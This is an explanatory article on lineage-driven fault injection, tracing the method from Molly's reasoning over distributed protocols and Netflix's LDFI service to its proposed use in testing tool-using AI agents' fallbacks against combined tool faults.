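# Lineage-driven fault injection for AI agents: finding the faults that defeat every fallback

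## Tool-using agents, their traces and the faults they meet

Lineage-driven fault injection tests whether a computer system can still do its job when parts of it fail. The tester starts with a successful run, works out what its success depended on, and then breaks those things to see whether the system finds another way. Computer scientists developed the method for databases and distributed systems, which are programs spread over several machines that communicate by messages.

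AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. Its tools fail as other software does: databases lock, web services time out, and files go missing. As of December 2026, no published system appears to apply the whole method to such agents, although published work covers many of its parts.

### The agent loop

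A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as running a shell command, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop ends when the model returns a message for the user with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

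The model's only information about a tool is the text that the harness appends. A database that is down appears as an error message, and a database that returns half its rows appears as a shorter table. The model also chooses each step after reading the last result, so a tester cannot tell from the code what the agent will do after an error and has to run it to find out.

In a made-up example, a company that keeps its accounts in dollars asks an agent to report last quarter's revenue in euros. The agent needs a revenue figure and an exchange rate, and it can get each from more than one source.

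| Letter | Resource | Use in the task |
|---|---|---|
| D | Sales database | Holds the revenue figure |
| H | Sales web service | Returns the revenue figure on request |
| F | Exported file | Holds a copy of the revenue figure |
| S | Shell | The agent's only means of reading F |
| R | Rate service | Returns the exchange rate |
| C | Configuration file | Holds an exchange rate |

A dedicated reader opens the configuration file without using the shell. In an ordinary run, the agent queries D, requests the rate from R, multiplies the two numbers and writes its report.

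### What a trace records and what it leaves out

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Codex records a tool call as an item with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. It then records the result as a separate item with the same identifier, so a reader can match every result to its call.

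Many production traces contain much less. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what a record of a tool call should contain. The record normally includes the tool's name, the call's identifier and the type of any error. The arguments and the result are optional because they may contain sensitive information. A team that keeps the defaults could see that the revenue agent called the database and then the rate service, but could not see the query or the figure that came back.

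The model's reasoning is harder to recover than the results of its tool calls. The Codex items that Bolin prints include a summary of the reasoning, with the rest encrypted. In long runs, the harness also compacts the conversation, replacing earlier items with a shorter list so that the prompt fits the model's limit. Anyone who reconstructs a run from the final prompt alone may therefore miss the early calls, unless the harness logged them separately.

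Even a complete trace shows the order of steps but not which steps depend on which. Suppose the revenue agent had also listed a directory and opened a help page before it queried D. The trace would include those calls but wouldn't show that they were irrelevant to the answer.

A trace also contains nothing about paths the agent did not take. The trace of the ordinary run above includes D and R, but a reader cannot tell from it that H, F, S and C exist, or whether the agent would have turned to them if D had refused the connection.

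### Faults

Engineers who study dependability distinguish a failure from the fault that causes it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. A service fails when it departs from the behaviour its client expects, for instance by returning an error instead of a result. The fault is the underlying cause, such as a bug or a wrong setting. Because an agent depends on its tools, a tool's failure is a fault from the agent's side. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes that fault by making a tool or resource return an error, respond late or return a corrupted result.

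Faults have many possible causes, but a calling program can observe only a few kinds of effect. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon reduce these to explicit errors, corrupted responses and delays, which may be infinite. A tester can therefore make D unavailable without deciding whether a disk failed or an administrator changed a password.

What an agent can do about a fault depends on how long it lasts. A transient fault clears on its own, while a persistent fault stays until someone repairs the cause. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) builds both into a test environment with real files and databases. Its transient faults are timeouts, network errors and locked databases, and a repeated call succeeds half the time. Its persistent faults are missing files, refused permissions and truncated results, so the same call keeps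 going wrong. Iannillo and colleagues add intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts.

Faults also differ in whether the agent can see them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a fault loud if it gives the agent an error message and quiet if the call appears to succeed. The quiet fault in Kraishan's tests keeps the type and shape of the true result but changes the content, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents catch quiet faults much less often than loud ones.

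A fault's persistence and visibility vary independently. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to define four kinds of fault, all of which could occur in the revenue task.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | D reports a lock, then answers on the second attempt | D rejects the agent's credentials every time |
| **Silent** | H returns an outdated total once, then the current one | F lacks the last month of sales |

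Iannillo and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by using a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. Of the failures that went into their fault profile, 91.3% were permanent, 0.75% were transient, and the rest were intermittent. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, wrong or invalid content without an error 19.1%, and delays or missing responses 9.7%. The transient share is almost certainly higher in daily operation, since people rarely report a glitch that has already gone away. The paper makes a similar point and treats its mix of faults as a stress test. The share of wrong or invalid content may also be too low, since people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

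### Retries and fallbacks

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines the usual responses to a failure. A retry performs the failed activity again, at once or after a delay. A failover performs it against another copy of the same service. A fallback uses a different mechanism to reach the same result. The revenue agent is retrying if it queries D a second time, and falling back if it queries H instead.

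A retry can be enough for a transient fault, but a persistent one requires the agent to use a fallback or stop. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) organises its tests around this difference. In some episodes, the original tool can still work on a later attempt. In others, it stays blocked and the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every viable path stays blocked, and the agent should stop and refer the problem to someone else.

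In conventional software, an engineer writes each fallback in advance as a branch in the code. A developer can also give an agent fallbacks in advance by listing alternative tools in its instructions. The agent may then work out other, unlisted alternatives during a run.

### Checking the outcome

A fault test has to check whether the agent succeeded, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of that. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) formalizes this idea with a verifier that takes the state of the environment before and after the run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

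For the revenue task, the outcome check would compare the reported euro figure with one the tester calculated from trusted copies of the accounts and the exchange rate. An independent check is essential when faults are silent, because an agent that converts an incomplete total will report it in the same form, and perhaps with the same confidence, as a correct one.

An agent given the same task twice may act differently, so one run is rarely enough to judge a fault's effect. Kraishan found that two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Different end states do not always mean that one run failed, since some tasks have several acceptable results. But a tester who injects a fault and sees the run go wrong cannot yet blame the fault, because the run might have gone wrong without it.

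### Why one fault at a time is not enough

Most fault tests of agents disturb one thing. In the typical procedure that *SSCBench* (2026) describes, the tester picks a task, intervenes at a tool interaction, records the trace and derives the outcome. Kraishan's faults fire once per run. Kaynar and colleagues give each task a single fault target and make sure that an alternative path exists. Once Zhu and colleagues' injector has disturbed one tool in a group of interchangeable tools, it leaves the others alone. These designs suit measuring how well agents recover, because an agent can only recover if something still works, but they cannot show what happens when the alternatives fail as well.

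In the revenue task, a tester could disable each of the six resources in turn. With D down, the agent can ask H. With H down, it can use D as usual and never notice the fault. Every single fault leaves at least one way to finish, so a competent agent could pass all six tests. The tester would learn that the system has fallbacks, but not which combinations of faults would leave the agent no way to finish.

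Amazon had this problem on its retail website around 2001. According to AWS, each web server displayed shipping speeds from its own cache, a store of recent answers, and queried the central database directly if that cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and the load locked it up. The failure took down the whole website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide. A test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the flaw appeared only when many caches failed together.

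Testing every combination of faults quickly becomes impractical as the number of resources grows. If each resource is either working or faulty, *n* resources have 2^*n* combinations, including the one with no faults. Six resources give 64, which is manageable. Twenty give 1,048,576, which would take about two years to test at one minute per run, and thirty give more than a billion. If each resource can fail in three ways, with an error, a delay or a corrupted result, it has four possible states, and the six resources in the revenue task give 4^6, or 4,096, combinations. Repeating each test to account for the agent's variability multiplies the number of runs again.

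Testers can reduce the number of fault sets by limiting their size. Fifty possible faults produce 20,876 sets of three or fewer, which is far below 2^50 but still requires a great many agent runs, and the limit misses any weakness that takes more than three faults to expose. Random selection takes fewer runs but is less likely to find a combination that causes a failure. Gupta draws faults at random for each call. If every call fails independently with probability 0.2, three particular calls all fail in 0.2^3, or 0.8%, of the runs that make them.

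Another option is to have someone who knows the system choose the faults. Chen and colleagues' tests include episodes that block every viable path, which depend on a list of those paths compiled for each domain. Alvaro and Tymon observe that in distributed systems, specialists study how a service behaves, form a mental picture of its redundancy and choose faults accordingly. This takes scarce expertise, and the work has to be repeated whenever the system changes.

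A tester usually has a trace of a successful run. The trace shows at least one path that worked, so it is a better starting point than the full list of fault combinations. The question is how far the tester can work out, from that one run, which faults would have left the agent no way to succeed.

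## How lineage-driven fault injection reasons backward from a success

A tester who knows what a success depended on can rule out most fault combinations without running them. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) presents a testing method based on this idea and a prototype called Molly. *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) gives a full account of both, including the proofs.

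A user gives Molly a distributed program, some inputs, a definition of a correct outcome and limits on the faults. Molly simulates the program once without faults. It then works out which faults could have prevented the correct outcome and simulates the program again with those faults, until a run produces an incorrect outcome or no candidate faults remain.

### Why the search starts from a success

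*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) sets out the two insights behind the method. The first is that fault tolerance is redundancy. A system tolerates a fault because it has another way to reach the same outcome, so a tester who knew all the ways could tell which faults the system survives. The second is that the search should start from a successful outcome and work back to its causes. Asking how a particular good result came about, and what could have gone wrong on the way, leads to a short list of things to break, whereas asking whether anything bad could ever happen gives a tester no direction.

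For example, the message queue Kafka keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. One replica, the leader, receives each write and forwards it to every replica listed as up to date. A separate service, Zookeeper, maintains that list. Suppose a write is safe at the end of a run. One reason is that replica *b* has a copy. It has the copy because the leader forwarded the write, and the leader forwarded it because *b* was on the list. Replica *b* was on the list because its acknowledgements had arrived in time.

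Most of these steps follow from the program's logic and would happen again in any run that reached the same point. The exceptions are the messages, which a network can lose. A tester should therefore try dropping *b*'s acknowledgements, even though they have no obvious connection to the safety of a write.

Database researchers call this kind of explanation data lineage, or provenance. It is a graph of the data and steps that produced a result. When a result has several independent explanations, such as copies on two replicas, each is a support, meaning a set of resources that can produce the result by itself.

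### Why Molly needed programs written in Dedalus

Few programs record their own lineage, so Molly accepts only programs written in Dedalus, a research language in which a whole distributed program consists of if-then rules about data. The rule below sends a broadcast.

`log(Node2, Pload)@async :- bcast(Node1, Pload), node(Node1, Node2);`

The part after `:-` is the condition and the part before it is the conclusion. If Node1 is broadcasting some payload and knows of Node2, then Node2 will later have that payload in its log. The `@async` mark shows that the step crosses the network, so it may fail.

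Because every rule states its conditions, Molly can collect lineage automatically. For each rule, it adds a companion rule that has the same conditions and records which data satisfied them. After a run, Molly traces the outcome back to the inputs by looking up which rule produced it, which records that rule used, which rules produced those records, and so on.

Molly also represents faults as data. It rewrites the program so that sending a message requires an entry in a table called `clock`, which lists a sender, a receiver and a time. Deleting one entry loses one message. Deleting all of a machine's entries from some time onward crashes the machine. Alvaro and Tymon describe the whole method as a database query that finds which changes to the stored facts would change a given result.

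Languages other than Dedalus could work if they met the same needs, which Alvaro lists as identifying the outcome, tracing its lineage in detail, and controlling which messages arrive. Erlang and Akka are candidates because they make communication explicit. Alvaro and colleagues call the restriction to Dedalus largely historical. At Netflix, where nobody was going to rewrite the services, they used request traces instead of detailed lineage.

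### The loop, worked through on a stored write

The search alternates between running the program forward and reasoning backward from the result:

1. Run the program without faults and check that the outcome is correct.
2. Extract the lineage of the outcome and separate it into supports.
3. For each support, write a clause that lists the faults that would break it.
4. Find a set of permitted faults that satisfies every clause. If there is none, stop.
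5. Inject that set and run the program again.
6. If the outcome fails, report a bug. If it survives, add a clause for each support that the new run revealed, and go back to step 4.

In *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, Alvaro and Andrus illustrate the method with a small storage system. A client writes a value by sending it in two broadcasts, each of which reaches replicas A and B, and both replicas store it. The write is stable if at least one replica received it from either broadcast, so the lineage contains four supports, one for each combination of broadcast and replica.

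| Support | Clause: faults that would break it |
|---|---|
| Replica A, through broadcast 1 | RepA or Bcast1 |
| Replica A, through broadcast 2 | RepA or Bcast2 |
| Replica B, through broadcast 1 | RepB or Bcast1 |
| Replica B, through broadcast 2 | RepB or Bcast2 |

Each name in a clause is a variable that is true if the tester injects that fault. A clause is true if at least one of its faults occurs, because a support fails when any of its members fails. To prevent the outcome, the tester has to break all the supports, so the clauses are joined by "and":

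(RepA ∨ Bcast1) ∧ (RepA ∨ Bcast2) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast1) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast2)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A formula with "or" inside its clauses and "and" between them is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). CNF is the usual input for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make the whole formula true.

This formula is small enough to solve by hand. If replica A keeps working, RepA is false, and the two clauses that contain it can only be true if both broadcasts fail. The same holds for replica B. So either both replicas fail or both broadcasts do, which gives two minimal cuts, {RepA, RepB} and {Bcast1, Bcast2}. A minimal cut is a set of faults that breaks every known support but would no longer do so if the tester removed any fault from it. Of the 16 combinations of the four faults, nine leave a support intact and need no test. The other seven each contain at least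 one minimal cut.

The lineage graph includes the client, but the clauses leave it out because of a choice about which faults to consider. If the tester could also stop the client before it sent anything, the client would appear in every clause, and stopping it would be a cut of size one.

A cut is still only a hypothesis at this stage, because it takes account only of the paths that the first run revealed. Suppose the tester injects {Bcast1, Bcast2}, and the client, having received no acknowledgement, sends a third broadcast. The write survives, and the new run's lineage contains two supports that were not there before. They add two clauses:

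(RepA ∨ Bcast3) ∧ (RepB ∨ Bcast3)

Losing broadcasts 1 and 2 makes neither of these true, so {Bcast1, Bcast2} is no longer a cut. The tester would also have to drop the third broadcast, so the minimal cut becomes {Bcast1, Bcast2, Bcast3}. The cut {RepA, RepB} doesn't change, because the third broadcast also has to reach one of the two replicas.

*Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) describes a web-service example of the same thing. The first run suggests that the failure of any one of four services, including the ratings service, could spoil the response. When the tester disables the ratings service, the application reads ratings from a cache. The cut {Rating} then becomes {Rating, Rating_cache}, and the other three cuts stay the same.

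Each experiment therefore either exposes a bug or adds clauses that rule out further candidates. In the stored-write example, the tester never again has to consider losing broadcasts 1 and 2 unless broadcast 3 is lost too.

Molly's own clauses are more detailed, because its faults happen at particular times. Suppose a support needs the message that machine A sends to machine B at time 3. In the notation that Alvaro uses, its clause is:

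O(A,B,3) ∨ C(A,1) ∨ C(A,2) ∨ C(A,3)

O(A,B,3) means that the network loses the message A sends to B at time 3, and C(A,1) means that A crashes at time 1. The clause includes earlier crashes because a machine that has already crashed cannot send the message. Molly adds clauses that limit the faults and passes the whole formula to a SAT solver. Listing only the minimal cuts efficiently takes some extra technique.

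### Which faults Molly may inject

An unrestricted adversary can defeat any distributed program by dropping every message. Such a test would be useless, so Molly works within a failure specification of three numbers.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EOT, "end of time" | How many steps the simulated run may last |
| EFF, "end of finite failures" | The last step at which the network may lose a message |
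| Crashes | How many machines may crash, each permanently |

The specification ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ allows a run of up to six steps, with message loss in steps 1 to 4 and at most one crash. Molly keeps EFF below EOT so that the program has time to recover after the last lost message. Otherwise a program that retries correctly could fail the test only because the run ended too soon. If EFF is zero, machines can crash but every message between working machines arrives.

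These limits decide when the stored-write search ends. Suppose the three broadcasts go out at steps 1, 2 and 3, with EFF set to 2 and Crashes to 1. The tester cannot drop the third broadcast or crash both replicas, so neither minimal cut is allowed. The search stops, and the storage system passes. If EFF were 3, the tester could drop all three broadcasts and would have to try doing so.

Molly normally sets EOT and EFF itself. It starts with no message loss and lengthens the run until the program does something worth checking. It then allows message loss for longer and longer periods. If it finds a violation, it lengthens the run again to check whether the program recovers. It stops when it finds a lasting violation or when the user's time limit expires.

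In the model, crashed machines cannot restart, so Molly does not test recovery after a restart. The model also excludes Byzantine faults, in which a machine sends wrong or contradictory information. The quiet faults that Kraishan injected into agents' tool results would be Byzantine, so Molly's published results don't cover them.

Molly's other large omission is timing. It simulates all machines in step and delivers messages in a fixed order. This greatly reduces the number of runs but hides bugs that depend on delay or reordering. Alvaro notes that this matters most for consensus protocols, which machines use to agree on a value, because these protocols must work without being able to tell a slow machine from a dead one. If Molly finds that the consensus protocol Paxos tolerates a set of faults, that does not mean Paxos always finishes.

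### A game between a programmer and an adversary

Alvaro presents the method as a game between a programmer and an adversary, and Molly automates the adversary's role. The programmer submits a program, and the adversary watches it run and chooses faults for the next run. The adversary wins the round if the program then breaks its correctness rule, and the programmer wins if the adversary runs out of permitted moves.

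The task is reliable broadcast. Machine A has a message for machines B and C. If any working machine has logged the message, every working machine must log it. The adversary may drop messages up to step 2 and may crash one machine.

In the first round, A sends the message once to each of the others. The lineage of B's log entry contains a single message from A, so the adversary drops that message and wins.

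The programmer then makes A resend the message at every step. The adversary can no longer win by dropping messages alone, because it must stop dropping them after step 2, while A keeps sending. But every copy in the lineage still comes from A, so the adversary can let a copy reach C, drop the one for B, and crash A before it resends. Crashing A at the start would not break the rule, because no working machine would have the message and so the others would not need to have it. Molly skips fault sets that satisfy the rule this way.

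In the third round, the programmer makes every machine that has the message send it to all the others at every step. The program now has redundancy in space, since B can receive the message from either A or C, and redundancy in time, since each of them keeps sending it. The adversary can no longer stop B from receiving the message. The lineage of one fault-free run is enough to show this, because it contains all the redundancy.

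A practical program would not send forever, so in the fourth round each machine stops once it receives an acknowledgement. In the fault-free run the acknowledgements arrive promptly, so the lineage shows few attempts. Losing A's message to B, plus either A's message to C or C's relay to B, looks to the adversary like a cut. When the adversary tries it, the missing acknowledgements cause more sending, which creates new supports. This repeats until the adversary has used up its permitted faults, and the programmer wins.

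The last program is a well-known broadcast protocol from the research literature. When a machine receives a message for the first time, it sends a copy to all the others. The protocol is redundant in space, because B can get the message from A or C, but not in time, because each machine sends its copies only once. The adversary drops A's message to B at step 1 and C's messages to A and B at step 2. B never receives the message, because A and C have already sent their copies and won't try again.

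The protocol's designers proved it correct for a setting in which machines can crash but the network delivers every message. It fails here because the programmer used it where messages can be lost. A tester who only counts a system's alternatives would miss this, because the count doesn't show whether the same fault can defeat all of them or whether anything retries afterwards.

### What Molly found

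Alvaro applied Molly to 14 fault-tolerant programs. It found bugs in seven and, within the limits tested, none in the other seven. To measure how much the lineage contributed, Alvaro built a version of Molly that chose faults at random in the same simulator. The table shows how many runs each version needed to find a bug, with the random version's figures averaged over 25 attempts.

| Program | Possible fault combinations | Runs, Molly | Runs, random |
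|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, sent once | 4,100 | 2 | 4.08 |
| Broadcast, repeated by the sender | 40,700 | 3 | 75.24 |
| Broadcast, passed on once | 262,000 | 5 | 116.16 |
| Two-phase commit | 24 | 2 | 5.48 |
| Two-phase commit with collaborative termination | 36 | 3 | 8.56 |
| Three-phase commit | 2.43 × 10^26 | 55 | 40.60 |
| Kafka replication | 1.85 × 10^25 | 38 | 1,183.12 |

Molly's advantage was largest for Kafka, where random injection needed about 31 times as many runs. But random injection was quicker on three-phase commit, despite the huge number of possible fault combinations. Random testing can work well in a large search space if a good share of the combinations cause a failure. Lineage is most useful when failures are rare and require particular faults to coincide.

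The three commit protocols let several machines agree on whether to carry out a transaction. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks the participants to prepare, collects their votes and announces the decision. Molly crashed the coordinator between the votes and the announcement, which left the participants waiting indefinitely. The collaborative version lets participants ask each other for the decision when the coordinator stops responding. Molly found that the same crash still blocks them, because none of them has received the decision.

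Three-phase commit adds another round of messages and uses timeouts so that no machine waits forever. It works if the network never loses messages. When Molly was allowed to drop messages, it found a run in which the coordinator detected that one participant had crashed and aborted the transaction, while two other participants treated the coordinator as failed and committed it. As Alvaro points out, this is arguably worse than waiting, because the machines now disagree about whether the transaction committed.

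The Kafka bug also needs two kinds of fault. A temporary network problem cuts replicas *b* and *c* off from the leader and from Zookeeper, and they drop off the list of up-to-date replicas, leaving only the leader. The leader accepts a write, has no replica to forward it to, and confirms to the client that the write is safe. Then the leader crashes and the write is lost, even though a system with three replicas should survive one crash and each component behaved as its designers intended.

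These results show that Molly can find serious bugs, but the bugs were already known. The commit protocols' weaknesses were textbook knowledge, and Kyle Kingsbury, who tests distributed databases, had discovered the Kafka bug by hand. Alvaro also knew roughly where to look. The 18-line Dedalus model of Kafka represented Zookeeper as a single machine, on the assumption that the bug lay between the two systems. A cut found in a model like this still has to be checked against the real software.

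In *Growing a protocol*, Ramasubramanian, Dahlgren and colleagues used the method more realistically, on successive models of a new replication protocol for the search engine Elasticsearch. In one version, each write had a number, and a replica that had already seen that number saved work by acknowledging the write without storing it. The method found a run in which the main replica failed after sending a write to only some of the others. A replica that had missed the write took over and gave the same number to a new write, so the replicas that had received the first write acknowledged the new one and discarded it. A later, more complicated optimisation produced no such failure. Engineers routinely make changes like these, often without checking the protocol again.

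Random testing can find bugs, but it can rule them out only by trying every combination of faults. Molly can often rule them out with few runs. In at most 120 seconds per program, it covered 6.2 × 10^76 combinations with 187 runs for Flux, a protocol that keeps two copies of a data stream identical, and 8.07 × 10^18 combinations with 11 runs for the broadcast in which every machine keeps sending. The version with acknowledgements took 673 runs to cover only 3.08 × 10^13 combinations, because its retries appear only when something fails. An agent's fallbacks also appear only when something fails, so we should expect a search on agents to need more runs than the most favourable figures suggest.

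### What "no bugs within bounds" depends on

When Molly reports a bug, it has already simulated the faults and the outcome has failed, so the report is reliable at least for the model. A report of no bugs means that no permitted combination of faults can prevent the outcome for the given inputs. That is a much stronger claim, since Molly has run only a tiny share of the combinations. For the loop described above, the claim depends on five premises.

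1. The outcome is checkable. After any run, a test can decide whether the outcome was correct. Molly's users write this test as a rule of the form "if this holds, then that must hold".

2. The lineage is complete. Each clause lists every permitted fault that could break its support. If replicas A and B secretly shared a disk, one disk fault would destroy the stored write, but no clause would mention the disk and the tester would never try it.

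3. Runs are repeatable. The same inputs and the same faults always lead to the same result. Molly can look for bugs in programs that make random choices, but Alvaro says that certifying them as bug-free would need further research.

4. The set of paths is bounded. The program has a limited number of ways to reach the outcome, so the search eventually runs out of new supports. Molly ensures this by limiting the length of the run.

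5. Extra faults never help. A support with no faulty members produces the outcome regardless of what else has failed. It follows that if some faults prevent the outcome, adding another cannot rescue it.

Suppose the search ends without finding a bug. Then no permitted set of faults breaks every known support, because otherwise the search would have continued. So under any permitted set of faults, at least one known support stays intact, and by the fifth premise it produces the outcome.

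The fifth premise is true of any program whose rules depend only on what is present. In such a program, losing a message can remove conclusions but never add any. But many programs also act on absences. Under the rule "send again if no acknowledgement has arrived", for example, a lost acknowledgement causes an additional message.

A search can miss a bug that depends on something being absent. Suppose a replica in the storage system treats itself as out of date if it receives broadcast 2 without broadcast 1, so it acknowledges broadcast 2 but does not store it. The client retries with broadcast 3 only if it receives no acknowledgement. Losing broadcast 1 alone then destroys the write, while losing both broadcasts triggers a retry that saves it. A tester whose clauses covered only what was present in the first run would treat losing broadcast 1 as harmless because broadcast 2 was intact, and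 would never test that fault alone.

Dedalus programs may refer to the absence of a fact, as long as no fact depends, directly or indirectly, on its own absence. Alvaro offers three ways for Molly to handle these absences. Molly can ignore the reasons for an absence, which is fast but may miss bugs. It can create stand-in records for the missing facts, which seems to work well in practice. Or it can use the program's rules to find every fact that might have prevented the missing one, and treat each as a possible cause. In the storage example, this last option would identify broadcast 1 as the reason the replica was not out of date, and Molly would try losing that broadcast. This option tends to include too many causes, but Molly tests each one before reporting it, so the result is extra runs rather than false alarms.

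The formal completeness theorem uses this cautious option and covers a more thorough procedure than the loop above. The procedure derives one formula from the fault-free run and tests every permitted solution, without discarding any when a new fallback appears. It can therefore do without the fifth premise, but it requires the program's rules. A language model has no such rules to examine, so a tester who applies the loop to an agent has to assume that extra faults never help, or find out by experiment.

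## Learning a system's fallbacks from ordinary request traces

Molly accepts only Dedalus programs, so it always has detailed lineage. Netflix had no such lineage for its streaming service, which runs on microservices. These are small programs that call one another over a network and that separate teams update independently. Alvaro and colleagues adapted lineage-driven fault injection to the service without rewriting the service itself.

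They already had a tracing service that recorded which microservices each request used, and a fault injection service called FIT that could make a chosen call fail for a single request. They still needed substitutes for complete lineage, a clear test of success, and the ability to run the same request again.

### What a call graph leaves out

A call graph shows which services helped answer a request and which called which. In one example from Netflix, a request involves an API service, a ratings service, a playlist service and a playlist cache. The graph resembles lineage but is coarser, because it shows only whole services, while Molly's lineage follows individual pieces of data.

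A more serious problem is that a call graph shows only one way to answer the request. In the stored-write example, a single run revealed four supports because the system made its copies every time. Many of Netflix's fallbacks run only when something fails, so an ordinary trace doesn't contain them. The whole graph becomes one clause:

(API ∨ Ratings ∨ Playlist ∨ Cache)

This clause rules out only one of the 16 combinations, the one with no faults. A tester with no other information would have to try the other 15 by brute force.

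The clause may also include services that the request could do without, because a call graph doesn't show which calls are optional. In *FastFI*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) disabled one call at a time in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop built from microservices. Across three types of page, 17 of the 19 faults produced an error. The other two involved the advertising service, which the shop treats as optional.

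### How a surviving request reveals a fallback

The Netflix team learned the fallbacks from experiments that didn't break anything. If the tester disables a service and the user still gets a good response, the call graph of that request shows how the system responded without it. This graph is another support, so the tester adds it to the model as another clause. The search then proceeds as in Molly, except that the model is long-lived and collects graphs from many requests.

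Netflix's *Automated Failure Testing* (2016), a blog post about the project, gives the example of a request that uses the API (A), ratings (R), playlists (P) and a service labelled B. The playlist service has a fallback, labelled PF.

| Experiment | Result | Clause added | Minimal cuts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Succeeds with A, R, P and B | A ∨ R ∨ P ∨ B | {A}, {R}, {P}, {B} |
| Disable R | Succeeds with A, P and B | A ∨ P ∨ B | {A}, {P}, {B} |
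| Disable P | Succeeds with A, PF and B | A ∨ PF ∨ B | {A}, {B}, {P, PF} |

Disabling R shows that ratings are optional, because nothing took their place and the request still succeeded. Disabling P brings PF into view for the first time. From then on, the tester has no reason to disable P unless PF fails too. (The post also lists {PF} as a solution by itself, but this is a slip, since the request can still use P.)

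Netflix calculated all the solutions and chose at random among the smallest, so it tried single faults before pairs. When a set of faults broke the request, later experiments could skip any larger set that contained it.

### Judging success from the user's device

Molly's users define success as a rule about stored data. At Netflix, the obvious equivalent was the HTTP status code, a number a web service returns with each response to report success or an error, but applications used these codes inconsistently. Some responses with the success code, "200 OK", still caused an error that the user could see.

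The team matched the requests with injected faults to reports that televisions, games consoles and browsers already sent about whether the app was working. Some experiments produced no reports because the fault had also disabled error reporting. The team counted a missing report as a failure, since it preferred a needless investigation to an overlooked bug.

A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the injected fault, so a single failure is weak evidence of a bug. Netflix ran each experiment for 20 to 30 seconds on a tiny share of users and aimed to get at least ten good examples from each. The team discarded any request in which the intended fault had not occurred, and recorded a bug only if more than 75% of the remaining requests failed.

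With exactly ten requests, this rule requires eight failures. If requests fail independently, a fault that breaks 90% of them would meet the threshold in about 93% of experiments, but one that breaks 60% would in only about 17%. The rule screens out chance errors but also misses many faults that harm users intermittently. A miss can also mislead the rest of the search, because a call graph is then added to the model from a fallback that works less than half the time.

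A comparison group deals with chance errors more directly. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later Netflix platform that mostly tests one service's failure at a time. In the paper's example, the platform injects a fault for 1% of users, injects none for another 1%, and compares how often each group successfully starts a video. Error counts were still noisy, because a single device that kept failing could raise the count for its whole group. Engineers had to check the apparent weaknesses by hand.

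### A substitute for replay

The method must rerun the same request with different faults, which Netflix could not do safely. It had no full-scale test copy of its system, its services' data changed constantly, and teams released new versions at any time. Repeating a request could also repeat its side effects, such as a change to a user's account.

Alvaro and colleagues therefore treated similar requests from different users as repeats of a single request. They put two requests, *r* and *r′*, in the same class under this condition:

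*r* ~ *r′* if and only if interaction(*r*) = interaction(*r′*)

Here interaction(*r*) is the set of services in the call graph of *r* when nothing fails. It does not include the order of the calls or the connections between them.

A class should group requests that the same combinations of faults would stop, but requests that use the same services may differ in which faults stop them. Suppose two requests both use the ratings service, but only one can fall back on stored ratings. If an experiment happens to hit mainly requests with the fallback, the model will represent the whole class as having it. The tester will then stop injecting the ratings fault alone, even though that fault would break the other request.

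FIT needs its instructions before a request runs, but the call graph exists only afterwards. So Netflix had to predict each request's class from what it could see on arrival, such as the web address, device type and parameters.

The first version avoided machine learning by covering only requests made through Falcor, a Netflix library in which each request lists the data it wants. In an example from Alvaro and Andrus, a request for recent bookmarks, a playlist's name and ratings maps directly to the bookmarks, playlist and ratings services. The later paper's version used a classifier trained on production traces and assigned a class only when the classifier was confident. New software changes the classes, so Netflix checked them against fresh traffic every day.

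### The App Boot search

Netflix's main test case was App Boot, the request that loads a user's first list of videos when the app starts. It involves about 100 services, so there are roughly 2^100 combinations of faults.

In a run without faults, most of the data for App Boot came from caches. One of them, EC_MAP_LT, held the ready-made "list of lists of movies" that users see after logging in. In the model, losing this cache would break the request, so the LDFI service (the team's name for its implementation) tested that fault on a later App Boot request. The app still started. The new call graph showed that the API had replaced the cache with a call to a service named MAPLOLOMO, which compiled the list using two other services and three lower-level caches.

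In the simplified graph that Alvaro and colleagues print, six components replaced the cache. The cache was no longer a cut by itself, and six pairs took its place, each containing the cache and one of its replacements. The experiment increased the number of minimal cuts, but it also ruled out the vast number of combinations that disabled the cache and left the new graph intact.

The search ended after just under 200 experiments. The reported number of failures rose during 2016. Netflix's January post reported five, Alvaro and Andrus gave six in a March talk, and the October paper reported 11 critical failures that could stop users from streaming. All three accounts give about 200 experiments, and none explains the increase.

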